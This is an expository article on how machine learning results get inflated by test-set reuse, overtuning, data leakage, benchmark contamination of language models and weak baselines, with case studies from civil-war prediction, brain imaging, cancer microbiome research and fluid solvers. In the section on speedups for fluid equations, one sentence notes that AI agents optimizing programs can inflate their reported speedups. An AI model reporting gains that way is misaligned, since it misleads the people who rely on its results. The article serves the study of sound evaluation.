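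The study covers a mild form of test-set reuse, because random search doesn't react to earlier scores and each experiment covers one search rather than years of work by many groups on the same benchmark. The majority-vote attack shows what is possible when someone tries to exploit the scores. Ordinary researchers seldom try, and doing so is harder on benchmarks with many classes, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019).

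### When tuning on validation data backfires

Keeping the test set for the end doesn't remove the problem of selection, because researchers still have to choose between models on the validation data. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied how often a longer search leads to a worse model. During a search, the program always keeps the settings with the best validation score so far. Overtuning is the difference between the true error of the final choice and the lowest true error among all the choices it held along the way. Relative overtuning divides this by the largest improvement the search had achieved:

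relative overtuning = (final error − lowest error) / (initial error − lowest error).

If the initial settings have an error of 20%, the search reaches 15% at some point, and the final choice has 17%, then relative overtuning is 2/5, or 0.4. This means 40% of the improvement was lost. A value above 1 means the final model is worse than the one the researcher started with.

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed searches from seven earlier studies. Excluding the 38.5% of searches that barely improved on the initial settings at any point, they found no overtuning in about 60%, but in about 10% the final model was worse than the initial one. Overtuning varied widely between studies, from almost none in one to more than half of the searches in two others.

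Small datasets were the most vulnerable to overtuning. In the study that Schneider and colleagues examined most closely, using 5,000 examples instead of 500 cut the odds of overtuning by almost half. Repeating five-fold cross-validation five times, instead of using a single validation set, cut them by almost 40%. Both changes make the validation score less noisy, though repeated cross-validation takes much more computation.

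These findings are compatible with the reassuring ones about test sets. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, the standard error of its measured accuracy is four percentage points on a validation set of 100 examples and 0.4 points on a test set of 10,000. A search through 500 settings can easily find one that scores four points too high by chance on the smaller set, but it much less often finds one that is actually four points better. The Kaggle and ImageNet results apply to large test sets and ordinary competition between researchers. The results of Fregonara and colleagues apply to a short random search in which all methods get the same treatment. A medical study with a few hundred patients is closer to the conditions in which Schneider and colleagues found overtuning.

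Overtuning also has a different consequence from leakage. It leads the search to select one model when a better one was available, but a clean test set still gives an unbiased score for the selected model. If the researcher used the test set to make the selection, the published score is also too high.

### Finding leaks in code and data

Readers can rarely spot leakage from the paper alone. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, an earlier version of their study, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) report that nobody could have found any of the errors in the civil war research by reading the papers. A reader who has the code and data can check for each type of leakage.

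| Type of leakage | What to check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| No separate test set | Whether the code scores the model on rows it trained on | Overlap between files that the authors prepared earlier |
| Processing or feature selection on all the data | Whether the code splits the data first | Steps that the authors carried out before saving the shared dataset |
| Duplicates | Whether the same row or file is on both sides of the split | Near-copies, such as a cropped photograph |
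| Illegitimate features | Whether one feature predicts the target suspiciously well | Several features that each give away a little |
| Temporal leakage | Whether any training date is later than a test date | Old records that someone updated afterwards |
| Dependent samples | Whether a patient or other unit is on both sides | Links that the dataset doesn't record, such as family ties |
| Biased test sample | Which cases the code filters out | Cases that never entered the dataset |

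Another test, based on the textbook demonstration, is to shuffle the labels at random and rerun the whole analysis. With two equally common classes, the error should be about 50%, and a much lower figure means that information about the test labels is reaching the model. The shuffle has to come before the first step. If a researcher selects 100 features with the real labels and only then shuffles, the features no longer correlate with the labels, so the error returns to about 50% and the test misses the leak.

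Shuffling the labels also misses several types of leakage completely. It breaks the link between blood-pressure drugs and the diagnosis, so an illegitimate feature no longer helps the model. Two copies of a photograph will often get different labels, so memorising one doesn't help with the other. A normal result on shuffled labels therefore makes early feature selection unlikely, but it is only weak evidence against duplicates, dependent samples or illegitimate features.

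Researchers can check for the effects of reusing a test set by testing their models on new data. Fregonara and colleagues tried their selected CIFAR-10 models on the new test images from Recht and colleagues, and the advantage of the models tuned on the old test data disappeared. But new data can't reveal every leak. If a hospital supplies another thousand patient records, they will include the same column of blood-pressure drugs, and the model will do just as well on them. To find that error, someone has to know when doctors prescribe the drugs.

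## What leakage has done to published findings

Researchers who checked papers in their own fields found most of the known cases of leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan collected such reviews and added up the affected papers. They couldn't search systematically, because different fields have different names for the same mistakes. They counted 329 papers in 17 fields in their 2022 preprint and 294 papers, also in 17 fields, in the 2023 journal version. The latest table on their project site, from May 2024, has 648 papers in 30 fields.

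The total fell between the first two versions, probably because of stricter counting, even though the number of reviews rose from 20 to 22. The preprint lists all 62 papers from a radiology review and all 30 from a computer-security review as affected, while the table on the site lists 16 and 22.

Twenty of the 41 reviews now on the site come with the number of papers checked. Together, they found leakage in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. Reviewers tend to look where they suspect trouble, so this figure shouldn't be read as the share of all machine learning papers with leaks. The share ranges from 15% in one neuroimaging review to 100% in two others, and one review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 560 affected papers.

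Kapoor and Narayanan call their total a lower bound. Most reviewers read only the papers, so they miss errors visible only in the code. The total includes every paper found to have an error, even if its conclusion is right. To find out whether a conclusion still holds, someone has to correct the error and repeat the analysis, as Kapoor and Narayanan did for research on civil wars.

### Four papers on predicting civil wars

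Political scientists have long used logistic regression to study why civil wars start. This method gives each feature, such as national income, one coefficient, so the predicted risk can only rise or only fall as that feature increases. Starting in 2016, several papers reported that more complex models, such as random forests, predict civil wars much better. A random forest combines many decision trees and can learn that wars are common only within a narrow range of a feature's values.

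Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 papers from 2016 to May 2021, of which 15 predicted civil war and tested their models on separate data. Twelve of these shared all their code and data. Four of the twelve contained leakage, and only those four claimed that complex models beat logistic regression. All four appeared in leading political science journals.

Three of the papers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random case of war than to a random case of peace. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The fourth used accuracy. The table shows the best score for each kind of model, except in the last row, which compares AdaBoost, another method that combines simple models, with logistic regression.

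| Paper | Complex model, published | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, published | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues, 2016 (AUC) | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood, 2017 (AUC) | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Yu Wang, 2019 (AUC) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues, 2019 (accuracy) | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.972 |

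Muchlinski and colleagues had a test set in which more than 95% of the values were missing, and 70 of the 90 features had no values at all. They filled the gaps in the training and test data together, using a program that also used whether a war had started. A gap in a war case therefore received a value typical of wars. In the original data, the share of agricultural exports in the economy overlapped heavily between war and peace, but the filled-in values separated the two completely. They also fell within narrow ranges, which a random forest can exploit much better than logistic regression can.

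Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the effect in a simulation with one feature, whose average is one standard deviation higher in war cases than in peace cases. Even with no missing values, the best possible accuracy is 69%. If 95% of the values are missing at random, that limit falls to about 51%, because a model can only guess in most cases. But when Kapoor and Narayanan filled the gaps with the same program, the measured accuracy rose as they deleted more values.

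Colaresi and Mahmood, and later Wang, reused training data in which Muchlinski and colleagues had already filled in the missing values, about 17% of the total. Splitting the data afterwards could not undo the leak. Wang's paper was a published comment on the 2016 study, but neither it nor a second comment identified the error, which remained in the code that Muchlinski and colleagues revised in response.

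Kaufman and colleagues used features that revealed the outcome they were predicting, such as another dataset's count of civil wars in progress. They compared their models with a baseline that always predicts peace, which is right 86.1% of the time. Kapoor and Narayanan used a better baseline, which predicts that each country will have the same outcome as the year before. It is right 97.5% of the time, and none of the corrected models beat it.

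The corrections for the 2016 paper are less precise than they look in the table. The original program can't fill in a feature that has no values in the test set, so Kapoor and Narayanan had to switch to another program, and part of the drop may come from that change. The test set also contained only 19 outbreaks of war, which gives an AUC of 0.64 a standard error of about 0.07. The difference between 0.64 and 0.68 is therefore no evidence that logistic regression is better.

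For the 2017 paper and Wang's, Kapoor and Narayanan kept the original program and filled in missing values separately in the training and test data, which makes the comparison cleaner. Wang's paper also had many more outbreaks of war, 116. After the correction, its complex models' lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained Wang's models on the years before 1988 and tested them on later years, the best complex model fell further, to 0.77, while the best logistic regression scored 0.80. The corrections remove the evidence that complex models are much better at this task, though they don't rule out a small advantage.

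### Large and small leaks in brain research

The civil war papers show what leakage did in four cases. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) deliberately added leaks to analyses that had none. A connectome is a map of the connections in a brain. In most of their experiments, it recorded how strongly activity in each pair of 268 brain regions was correlated, which gives 35,778 numbers per person. The models used 5% of these to predict a person's age, attention problems and score on a reasoning test.

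The table shows results for one dataset of about 400 to 600 young people. The first row gives the correlation between predicted and true values without leakage, and the other rows show how much each leak changed it.

| Leak | Attention problems | Reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Selecting features on all the data | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Duplicating 20% of the participants | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
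| Splitting families between training and test data | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Correcting for scanner site on all the data | −0.01 to 0 | −0.01 to 0 | −0.01 to 0 |
| Removing the influence of background variables on all the data | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

Attention problems could not be predicted from these scans, but early feature selection produced a correlation of 0.48, which many researchers would publish. Age was already easy to predict, so leakage could add little. Early feature selection distorted results least in the largest dataset, which had almost 8,000 children.

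Splitting families between training and test data had a small effect partly because most participants had no relatives in the dataset. When Rosenblatt and colleagues used only twins, from another dataset, the leak raised the correlations by 0.02 to 0.04. In samples of 100 people from that whole dataset, the leak changed individual correlations for the reasoning test by anywhere from −0.34 to +0.25.

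Leakage can also change which brain connections a model relies on. After early feature selection, the model's coefficients correlated with those of the clean model at only 0.39 to 0.72, depending on the dataset and trait. A paper that interprets those connections could therefore be wrong about the brain even if its score is almost right.

Rosenblatt and colleagues also cite a prominent 2017 article on predicting suicidal thoughts in young people. Other researchers removed the leak from its feature selection and found that the model had no predictive power. The article, which had 254 citations, was later retracted.

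A more recent audit shows how several leaks can add up. In *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026) examined a program that detected autism from brain scans and questionnaires with a balanced accuracy of 0.999. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for people with autism and the accuracy for people without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

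Most of the apparent success came from the questionnaires. Each had ten questions, and the autism label recorded only whether the total passed a threshold, so a model with access to the answers only had to learn to add them up. Removing the questionnaires lowered the score by 0.362. The program had also used the test site to choose the model and had generated some of its predictions from the correct labels. Fixing these two problems lowered the score by another 0.080. Ubaida and colleagues then switched to the best system without leaks, which raised the score by 0.089. Finally, they stopped using the test site to correct for differences between scanners, which lowered the score by 0.013 to 0.632.

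The program had used a graph neural network, which treats the brain as a network of connected regions. On the scans alone, without leaks, it reached an AUC of 0.648, compared with 0.679 for a support vector machine, a much older method. The difference was not quite significant, but it gives no reason to prefer the more complex model. Ubaida and colleagues audited one program that they consider typical of this research, so their figures measure the effect of each error, not how many published papers contain it.

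### The cancer microbiome

In 2020, Poore and colleagues reported in *Nature* that almost every type of cancer has its own mixture of microbes. They analysed 17,625 samples covering 33 types of cancer, and their models used traces of microbial DNA to tell one type from the others, mostly with 95 to 100% accuracy. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023) and found two serious errors, only one of which resembles leakage.

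The other was a measurement error. Tumour samples contain mostly human DNA, and Poore and colleagues left more than a million human fragments in a typical sample after filtering. They compared these fragments with a database of microbes that did not include the human genome. Some of the bacterial genomes in the database contained stray human DNA, so the program classified human fragments as bacteria. In bladder cancer, Poore and colleagues counted an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* fragments per sample, while Gihawi and colleagues counted 36.

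The error that resembles leakage occurred when Poore and colleagues adjusted the counts to remove differences between batches of samples. The adjustment gave some types of cancer distinctive values even where the original counts were all zero. One virus, for example, was absent from all 79 samples of a cancer of the adrenal gland. After the adjustment, 71 of these samples had exactly the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 samples of any other kind had a value that low. A model could therefore recognise this cancer by a value that the adjustment had created.

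To test how much this mattered, Gihawi and colleagues took 66 groups of microbes and 12,803 tumour samples for which every original count was zero. They used the original code to train models on the adjusted values. The typical model recognised 94% of the tumours of its cancer type and correctly rejected 90% of the others. For 14 of the 32 types, the models did at least as well as the published ones by the team's measure.

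Austin and Korem objected that an adjustment can legitimately turn zeros into informative values. For example, if the adjusted value depends on the total count in a sample, two zeros can become different numbers because the samples really differ. Salzberg (2025), in *Reply to Austin and Korem*, answered that they had misstated the argument, which rested on two major errors in the original study. The objection makes the experiment with zeros weaker evidence of leakage, but it doesn't make the bacterial counts any more reliable. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, a later recount of 5,734 samples, also found that the published counts were often more than 1,000 times too high.

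*Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024 because of these criticisms, according to a correction by Pentimalli, Krstic-Demonacos and colleagues (2025) to an article that had cited it. By then, more than a dozen other studies had used its data. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin, who wrote one of those studies, repeated their analysis with an updated program, could not reproduce their results, and withdrew their study (*Retraction Note*, 2025).

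The original team still defends its conclusions. In *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, it says that the differences between cancers also appeared in an independent group of patients. The retraction removed the main evidence that nearly all cancers have distinctive microbes, but the narrower claim that some cancers are associated with microbes has better support. *The new microbiome on the block* cites decades of experiments that found microbes in at least a few types of tumour. Pourbahrighesmat, Tojjari and colleagues (2026), in *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*, report that several groups of patients with colorectal cancer had similar bacterial signatures in their stool.

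### When a language model has seen the test

Language models learn from huge collections of web text, which can include benchmark questions and their answers. Researchers call this benchmark contamination. It is the same problem as duplicates shared between training and test data, but outsiders usually can't search a company's training data for copies.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for contamination by giving models only the beginning of each question. One MATH-500 problem asks how many integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and then solved it. The table shows how often two models completed a question exactly when given its first 60%.

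| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

The last two tests appeared after Qwen2.5. Mathematical skill can't explain why a model can fill in the missing words of old questions but not new ones, so this is strong evidence that MATH-500 was in the training data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. These figures don't measure how much contamination raised the model's ordinary score, since it could probably have solved some of the memorised problems anyway.

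### Why random rewards seemed to work

Contamination may explain a surprising result from 2025, when Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

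Wu and colleagues confirmed that random rewards raised the Qwen model's MATH-500 score, as did rewards for matching a common wrong answer. Random rewards shouldn't teach a model anything. If a coin toss decides each reward, every answer has an expected advantage of zero, so without clipping the updates cancel out on average.

Clipping could break this balance. Suppose the model gives a token a probability of 0.85, and clipping limits the ratio of new to old probability to between 0.8 and 1.2. Once the probability falls below 0.68, clipping blocks further pushes down but still allows pushes up. The upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never blocks a push up. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and their effects roughly balance. Random rewards can therefore strengthen what a model already tends to do.

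Shao and colleagues think this would strengthen Qwen's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, while Wu and colleagues think it would strengthen the model's recall of memorised answers. To separate memory from skill, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have seen, such as long expressions with fractions and powers. On these problems, correct rewards improved the model steadily, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding poor answers quickly ruined its performance.

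This supports the contamination account but doesn't prove it, because the arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. They require long calculations rather than mathematical insight, and Wu and colleagues rewarded answers that were close as well as those that were correct. The model was also less certain of its tokens on the longer arithmetic problems, so clipping would have had less effect there even if memorization played no part.

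Some of the gain may come from the prompt format rather than from memory or clipping. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models scored much lower when the questions came in the official chat format, which they had not learned to use. Training under that format, even with correct rewards, mostly brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to the score it already had without the format. A paper that uses the lower score as its baseline will report this as an improvement in reasoning.

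*Checking the Checkers* also describes a competing explanation, in which the bias from clipping is too small to matter and random rewards help strong models, including some outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites experiments in which random rewards gave no consistent gain and sometimes made reasoning worse. The studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models, so the cause is still unclear. But if random rewards produce most of the gain on a benchmark, a new reward method's gain on that benchmark is weak evidence that the method works. A better test would include random rewards as a control, problems written after the model's release, and a second family of models.

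### How often leakage overturns a conclusion

Nobody knows what share of papers with leakage reached a wrong conclusion, because few reviewers repeat the analyses they criticise. Researchers are also more likely to reanalyse results that look too good, so well-known retractions probably overstate the damage from a typical leak.

Rosenblatt and colleagues' experiments are a better guide here because the researchers chose the leaks and traits without first looking for suspicious results. The table above shows all 15 combinations of their five leaks and three traits. In two, leakage made an unpredictable trait look predictable. In another two, it exaggerated a real correlation by about half. In the other 11, the correlation changed by less than 0.1. These proportions apply to one dataset, and serious distortion would be more common in a field with smaller samples or weaker effects.

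The proportions also depend on which leaks are common. Rosenblatt and colleagues think that early feature selection, the most damaging leak in their experiments, is probably rare. But 9 of the 41 reviews on Kapoor and Narayanan's site report it, including one that lists 48 of 71 clinical epidemiology papers as affected.

Claims that one method beats another are easier to overturn than claims that something is predictable at all, because a leak only has to help one method more than the other. After correction, the models of Colaresi and Mahmood and of Wang still predicted civil wars much better than chance, with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.82. But none of the four papers' corrected results supported the claim that complex models were far superior.

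## How weak or badly tuned baselines create apparent progress

A weak baseline creates apparent progress by giving the new method too little to beat, even if every number in the paper is correct. Leakage instead raises the new method's score. More runs and a clean test set make the scores of both the method and the baseline more reliable, but they don't make the baseline stronger. In the civil war research, one paper's corrected models easily beat a baseline that always predicts peace, but not one that repeats last year's outcome.

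A baseline can be weak in at least five ways, and one paper can easily combine several of them.

| Weakness | Example | What a fair comparison needs |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated method | The authors compare with a method that others beat years ago | The best method available |
| Default hyperparameters | The baseline uses a learning rate that someone chose for another dataset | Settings chosen for this dataset |
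| Less tuning | The authors try 50 configurations of their own method and 5 of the baseline | Similar effort for both |
| Wrong score | The authors copy a low score from an old paper, or test the baseline with an unsuitable prompt | A new, correct measurement |
| Unequal accuracy or compute | The authors time a rough, fast method against a precise, slow one | Equal accuracy or equal time |

### Fifty configurations against five

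Suppose methods A and B are identical, and the scores of randomly chosen configurations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. By the best-of-n calculation used earlier for seeds, the best of 50 configurations is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 5 is 1.16 above it. If A is tuned with 50 configurations and B with 5, A will lead by 2.2 points on average and score higher 91% of the time. If B is tuned with 25, the average lead falls to 0.6 points.

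When method A leads method B because it was better tuned, the lead is harder to remove than one from a lucky seed, because a better learning rate also helps in later runs. If another team retrains both methods with the published settings, new seeds and new test data, A will still win. The comparison ranks the two trained models correctly but not the methods themselves, and only more tuning of B will show this.

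### Rankings that depend on the tuning budget

Authors can show how much a score owes to tuning by plotting what Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, call expected validation performance. This is the validation score that the best of n random configurations would reach on average. Researchers who have tried N configurations can estimate it for any n up to N:

E[V*ₙ] = Σᵥ v · ( P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ ).

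The sum runs over the observed scores v, and P(V ≤ v) is the share of the N configurations that scored v or less. The exponent is n because the best of n configurations scores v or less only if all n of them do. Subtracting the second term leaves the probability that the best score is exactly v.

Suppose researchers try five configurations of each of two methods. The steady method scores 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74, and the sensitive one scores 40, 50, 65, 75 and 80.

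| Trials (n) | Steady method | Sensitive method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| 2 | 72.8 | 70.4 |
| 3 | 73.2 | 74.2 |
| 5 | 73.6 | 77.4 |

The steady method is the better choice for someone who can run only one or two trials, and the other method is better for someone who can run three or more. Readers can't see this if a paper reports only each method's best score, 74 and 80.

The estimates in the table are somewhat too low because the formula is biased, as Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) prove in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*. The formula treats the n trials as draws with replacement, so the same configuration can come up twice. Averaging the best score over every set of n different configurations removes the bias. For three trials of the sensitive method, this gives 77.0 instead of 74.2, though the ranking of the methods still changes from two trials to three.

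Card and colleagues found such reversals in real comparisons. In one, they tried 50 random configurations each of logistic regression and a convolutional neural network on a task that sorts film-review sentences into five classes by sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of fewer than 10 trials, and the neural network had the higher score for larger budgets. Measuring budgets in trials also favors the network, because each of its trials took 39 seconds on a graphics processor, while a logistic regression trial took 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor. Ten trials of the network therefore take as long as about 250 of logistic regression.

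Another comparison involved ELMo, an early language model whose outputs can serve as features for other programs. A previous paper had recommended leaving ELMo unchanged rather than training it further on each task. That worked best with a tuning budget of between about six hours and a day. With ten days, further training worked better, and with less than two hours, a simpler set of word features beat both.

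Readers usually can't tell how large a tuning budget a paper used. Of 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% reported at least some of their best hyperparameters, but only 10% reported the number of trials. Card and colleagues therefore estimated the budgets from the published scores in a paper that had introduced a new model for judging whether one sentence follows from another. They estimated that random search needs about 20 trials to reach the new model's score, but only 2 to reach the simplest baseline's. When every model had a large budget, all of them did substantially better than in the paper, and the best model depended on the budget.

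### A decade of search papers

In ad hoc retrieval, a program ranks the documents in a fixed collection by their relevance to a new query. In *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) asked whether programs had become better at this since 1998. A companion paper by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, describes how they went through eleven years of papers from one leading search conference and five from another, and found 108 with scores on collections from TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems.

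The usual score was mean average precision. For each relevant document, it takes the share of results down to and including that document that are relevant. It averages these shares over each query's relevant documents, then over all queries. If a query has two relevant documents and a program ranks them first and fourth, the average precision for that query is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75.

Dozens of papers reported improvements, often statistically significant, yet scores on the same collections showed no upward trend. The papers' baselines often scored below the median system in the original TREC evaluation. Terrier, a search program that anyone could download, scored 0.248 on the 1998 collection. Only four of the results published since Terrier's release in 2005 were higher. The 108 papers used 83 different test collections, many of them subsets or combinations of others, so few readers could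 have noticed the lack of progress.

Scores on another TREC task, finding key web pages on a topic, did rise over the years, so the lack of progress isn't an artefact of the survey method.

A technique that improves a weak baseline may not improve a strong system, because the strong system often already includes another technique that fixes the same problem. *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (Lin, 2018) cites follow-up work in which some techniques that improved a weak search system made a strong one worse.

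Lin also checked two new papers on neural networks for search, using a test collection from 2004. In the first paper, the best network scored 0.2971, and the best older method reported scored 0.2865. That older method, RM3, adds words from the top results to the query and searches again. Lin combined RM3 with a slightly better ranking formula, tuned the two together, and got 0.2973. The second paper called its baselines very strong. Its best network scored 0.272, while Lin's version of RM3 scored 0.2991 without joint tuning. The best entry in the original 2004 evaluation scored 0.3331.

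Lin chose these papers as examples, so they don't show how common the problem was. They do suggest that it persisted because researchers have little reason to tune a baseline carefully. Every improvement to the baseline reduces the gain they can report for their own method.

### An old network overtakes its successors

The LSTM, a neural network design from 1997 that reads text one word at a time, was for years the standard baseline for language models. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared it with two newer designs, the recurrent highway network (RHN) and a design called NAS that came from an automated search through thousands of candidates. Melis and colleagues gave each design the same number of weights and tuned them all with the same automatic tuner, using about 1,500 trials in a typical case.

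The table shows perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, for models with 24 to 28 million weights. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Design | Best earlier score | Score after retuning | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 10.7 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 3.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 4.3 |

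The LSTM went from last place to first. Melis and colleagues think the RHN gained less because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly than anyone had tuned the LSTM. Another group working at the same time got an LSTM down to 57.3, so the result doesn't depend on one laboratory's tuner.

Melis and colleagues also changed how the LSTM handled its inputs and outputs, so hyperparameters don't account for all of the 10.7 points. The LSTM's lead over NAS is less certain than its lead over the RHN. They tried the LSTM with one, two and four layers but NAS with only one, and the one-layer versions scored 59.5 and 59.7 respectively. They estimated that differences below 1.0 could be noise. On a second dataset, Wikitext-2, the one-layer LSTM clearly beat NAS, by 65.9 to 69.8. On a third, all three designs scored similarly, and none beat the best published RHN, which had trained for about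 ten times as long.

### Image generators, recommendations and metric learning

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of one neural network that makes images and another that tries to tell them from real ones. After the original GAN of 2014, researchers proposed many variants with different training objectives. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, compared seven of them using the same network design wherever possible. They tried 100 random configurations of each variant on each of four datasets, then trained the best configuration in each case 50 more times with different seeds. The study used the equivalent of 6.85 years of computing on one graphics processor.

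They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images after another neural network has encoded them. A lower distance is better. The table shows the mean and standard deviation for the more stable version of the original GAN and for two well-known successors.

| Dataset | Original GAN | WGAN | WGAN-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 6.8 ± 0.5 | 6.7 ± 0.4 | 20.3 ± 5.0 |
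| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 26.5 ± 1.6 | 21.5 ± 1.6 | 24.5 ± 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 55.8 ± 0.9 |
| CelebA (faces) | 55.0 ± 3.3 | 41.3 ± 2.0 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |

Lucic and colleagues conclude that most GAN variants can reach similar scores with enough tuning, and that none consistently outperformed the original GAN. A mediocre variant could beat a good one if it had a much larger tuning budget.

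The first conclusion seems a little too strong. WGAN did at least as well as the original on all four datasets, and its lead of 13.7 on faces is far too large to be explained by random seeds. But the results in each column come from only one search per dataset. Bouthillier and colleagues showed that repeating the final training doesn't reveal how much the result depended on luck in the search, so trying another 100 configurations might have found a better setting for the original.

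In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 neural methods for recommending products or films, all from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, often beat six of the seven. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

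Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, for example all photographs of the same species of bird. Papers on it had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of methods from a decade earlier. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim gave old and new methods the same network and tuning procedure, and found that the improvement over time was marginal at best. Some of the earlier papers had given the new method a better network than the old one, so the baseline would have been weak even if it had been well tuned.

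### Speedups for fluid equations

Engineers use partial differential equations to calculate how quantities such as pressure and velocity vary in space and time. Standard solvers divide space into a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to produce approximate answers faster.

Suppose a solver takes 100 seconds on a fine grid, with an error of 0.1%, and 1 second on a coarse grid, with an error of 2%. A neural network takes 2 seconds and also has an error of 2%. The network is 50 times faster than the solver on the fine grid, but at equal accuracy (on the coarse grid) it takes twice as long as the solver. Switching from the fine grid to the coarse one makes the solver itself 100 times faster. AI agents that optimize programs can inflate their speedups similarly.

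In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) set two rules for comparing the speed of machine learning with that of standard solvers. The two methods must have equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard solver must be efficient for the equation in question, because the best solvers can be orders of magnitude faster than others. They looked for every paper up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve an equation related to fluids and compared its speed with a standard solver. They left out one popular kind of network known to be slower than standard solvers.

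McGreivy and Hakim found 82 papers, of which 76 claimed to beat the standard solver. Of those 76, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule for fair comparison, two were doubtful, and 14 appeared to make a fair comparison. McGreivy and Hakim judged the papers themselves, but they counted a rule as satisfied when they were unsure. The papers whose comparisons appeared fair tended to claim smaller gains than the others.

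They then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. These ten came mostly from highly cited papers on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, and the table shows six of them.

| Problem | Speed of the neural network in the paper | Speed against the stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Flow of an incompressible fluid | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Flow of an incompressible fluid (another network) | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
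| Advection, or transport by a current | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation, a simple model of shock waves | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation (another network) | 22 to 75 times faster | 4 to 10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation, used to find pressure | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

In seven of the ten cases, the stronger baseline beat the neural network. That share may not hold for all 60 papers, because the ten were not a random sample and simple problems may favour standard solvers.

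Selective reporting makes the problem worse. McGreivy and Hakim also examined 60 random papers on the kind of network they had left out. Those papers' authors presumably knew that it was slower than standard solvers, but only 12% of the papers gave its relative speed anywhere in the text. Of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform a standard solver, 80% made the claim in the abstract. Someone who reads only the published speed comparisons will therefore see almost only successes.

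### Faster optimizers for language models

Most of the cost of a large language model goes into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. The optimizer is the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights, and the standard choice is AdamW. Many papers have claimed that new optimizers are 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten alternatives on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights.

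Several of the earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from GPT-3, a much larger model. Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in those settings and made AdamW about twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights. A claimed twofold speedup over AdamW could therefore come entirely from a badly tuned baseline.

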